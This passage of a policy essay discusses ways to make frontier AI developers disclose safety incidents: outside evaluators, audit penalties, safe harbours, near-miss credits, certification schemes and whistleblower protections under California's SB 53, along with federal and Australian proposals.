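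Bennett's proposal for continuous supervision also raises the problem of what counts as disclosure. An engineer may mention a strange result to an official over coffee. If the result later turns out to matter, the company will say it told the government, and the official may not remember. Supervisors would need to write down serious matters the day they heard them, even though a written record makes the conversation more like an investigation.

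Outside evaluators could do some of this work. METR's investigation at Anthropic is a temporary example, and the federal guidance recommends independent auditors and evaluators. An evaluator based permanently at a developer could read logs, watch tests and compare what happened with what the company reported. It could probably also pay its staff more than the government does.

The weakness of evaluation by invitation is that the company can ask the evaluator to leave. A contract may also stop the evaluator from telling the authorities what it sees. If the evaluator has to report serious findings to a regulator, the company has a reason to restrict its access. A law could solve this by requiring companies to give evaluators access and forbidding them to dismiss an evaluator over what it reported. The arrangement would then depend much less on trust.

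Illinois's audits come closer to this. According to Skadden, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send the report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. But an audit makes little difference to the company's decision unless the penalty is large enough. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20 per cent without an audit, and an auditor would find half of the incidents that everyone else missed. An audit would then raise the chance to 60 per cent. With Illinois's maximum penalty of $3 million, the expected sanction would rise from $0.6 million to $1.8 million, still less than the $4 million cost of scrutiny. With the European maximum, it would rise from $120 million to $360 million, more than even the cost of the delayed product.

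### Safe harbours, credits and certificates

Kolt and colleagues try to make reporting less harmful to companies by matching the information to the recipient. A government could receive the details of a test on dangerous pathogens, while other developers receive a warning about a flaw in their safeguards and the public receives a summary. This lets a company disclose a problem without handing its research to rivals. But each recipient then relies on the company to decide what to leave out, so the proposed sanctions for misreporting matter as much as the safe harbours.

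A safe harbour has to protect companies from the consequences they fear. In California, waiving the penalty when a company reports an incident would save it at most $1 million per violation. A promise that victims could not use the report in court, or that officials would decide within a week whether a release could go ahead, might be worth far more. But without the report, victims may have no way to prove what happened. Legislators could keep the report out of court while letting victims obtain the underlying logs, but a company's lawyers would value that protection less.

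Near misses need a different incentive, because a company that has broken no rule has no violation to be forgiven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protection from liability, or "good faith" credits that a regulator would take into account later. In work that Hoefer cites, the research institute GovAI also recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports.

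Companies could abuse credits by reporting dozens of trivial events to build up goodwill in advance. A regulator could give credit only for reports that contained new information, but it would then have to judge each one, and companies could no longer predict how much credit they would get. A body that cannot punish anyone may receive more reports of near misses, as NASA does from pilots, but it cannot offer credit because it has no penalties to reduce. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the choice between regulatory and non-regulatory agencies as a central part of the design. The two NIST and National Security Agency centres are non-regulatory.

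*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger reward for developers, protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join, and only certified developers would receive the protection. A company might disclose a great deal to a certifier to get it.

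The protection would not have helped OpenAI with Hugging Face, since no customer was involved. Certifiers might also compete for clients by asking fewer questions, and the government would have to discover this itself, much as in Bova's model of private auditors. If companies behave as they did in the American tax programme, those with the most to hide will stay out. They would still face lawsuits, so the threat of a lawsuit matters most for companies outside the scheme.

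### Staff who can speak

Whistleblower protection is the part of SB 53 most likely to bring a bad test result to light. Some employees can report a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it or make them sign a contract that forbids it. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no critical safety incident has occurred. An employee may therefore lawfully report a danger that the company has no duty to disclose.

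If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations but may be less help when no rule has been broken. Contractors and outside testers may have even less protection.

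Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report each month on the investigation, and share reports with directors every quarter. The channel depends on trust, because it gives the company a chance to fix the problem and disclose it first. Managers might use it to learn who is worried and what they know, and anonymity offers little protection if, for example, only three people saw a test. Illinois added further duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

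The effect on discovery could still be large. In the earlier example of 40 employees, if protection raised each employee's chance of telling the authorities from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one would tell them would rise from about 33 to 70 per cent. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is unlikely, since people in the same office talk to each other and share the same fears. But protection raises the chance of discovery for the matters that victims and security researchers can't see.

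### What legislators may do next

The most detailed advice on California's law, SB 53, comes from a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, and has no official status. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an arrangement in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. It says California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

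The law already relies on trust in developers but leaves out much of the verification. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or demand its logs. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident, so someone else will have to propose closing the gaps that Arnold and Llerena found.

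Anthropic proposed federal transparency rules in July 2025 that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and make it illegal to lie about following them. SB 53 has a similar ban on false statements, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Such a ban makes companies' reports more believable, but by itself it gives a company little reason to disclose something nobody has asked about.

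Delo reports that a federal bill on incident reporting has stalled in Congress. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September did not require them to notify regulators and set no deadline. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a process for developers to tell the government about incidents, according to Hoefer. Until that process has legal force, a company that uses it faces the problem Arnold and Llerena describe, where companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

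The new Congress may add whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that both could win large majorities in both parties. A bill that President Trump opposed would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin is arguing for such laws, and support for the general idea may shrink once legislators have to define an incident and choose a penalty.

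Australia has moved faster since the break-in at its Medicare portal. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and will create an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report. The government will consider requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed time and to allow independent assessments of their models. It will also consider a criminal offence for developers whose models do harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

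A company that reported an incident under those rules might be giving prosecutors evidence of that offence. If the penalty for not reporting were smaller than the penalty for the offence, the duty to report could lead some developers to disclose less. Australia could avoid this by barring prosecutors from using a prompt report against the company that made it, much as Germany does with data breach notifications.
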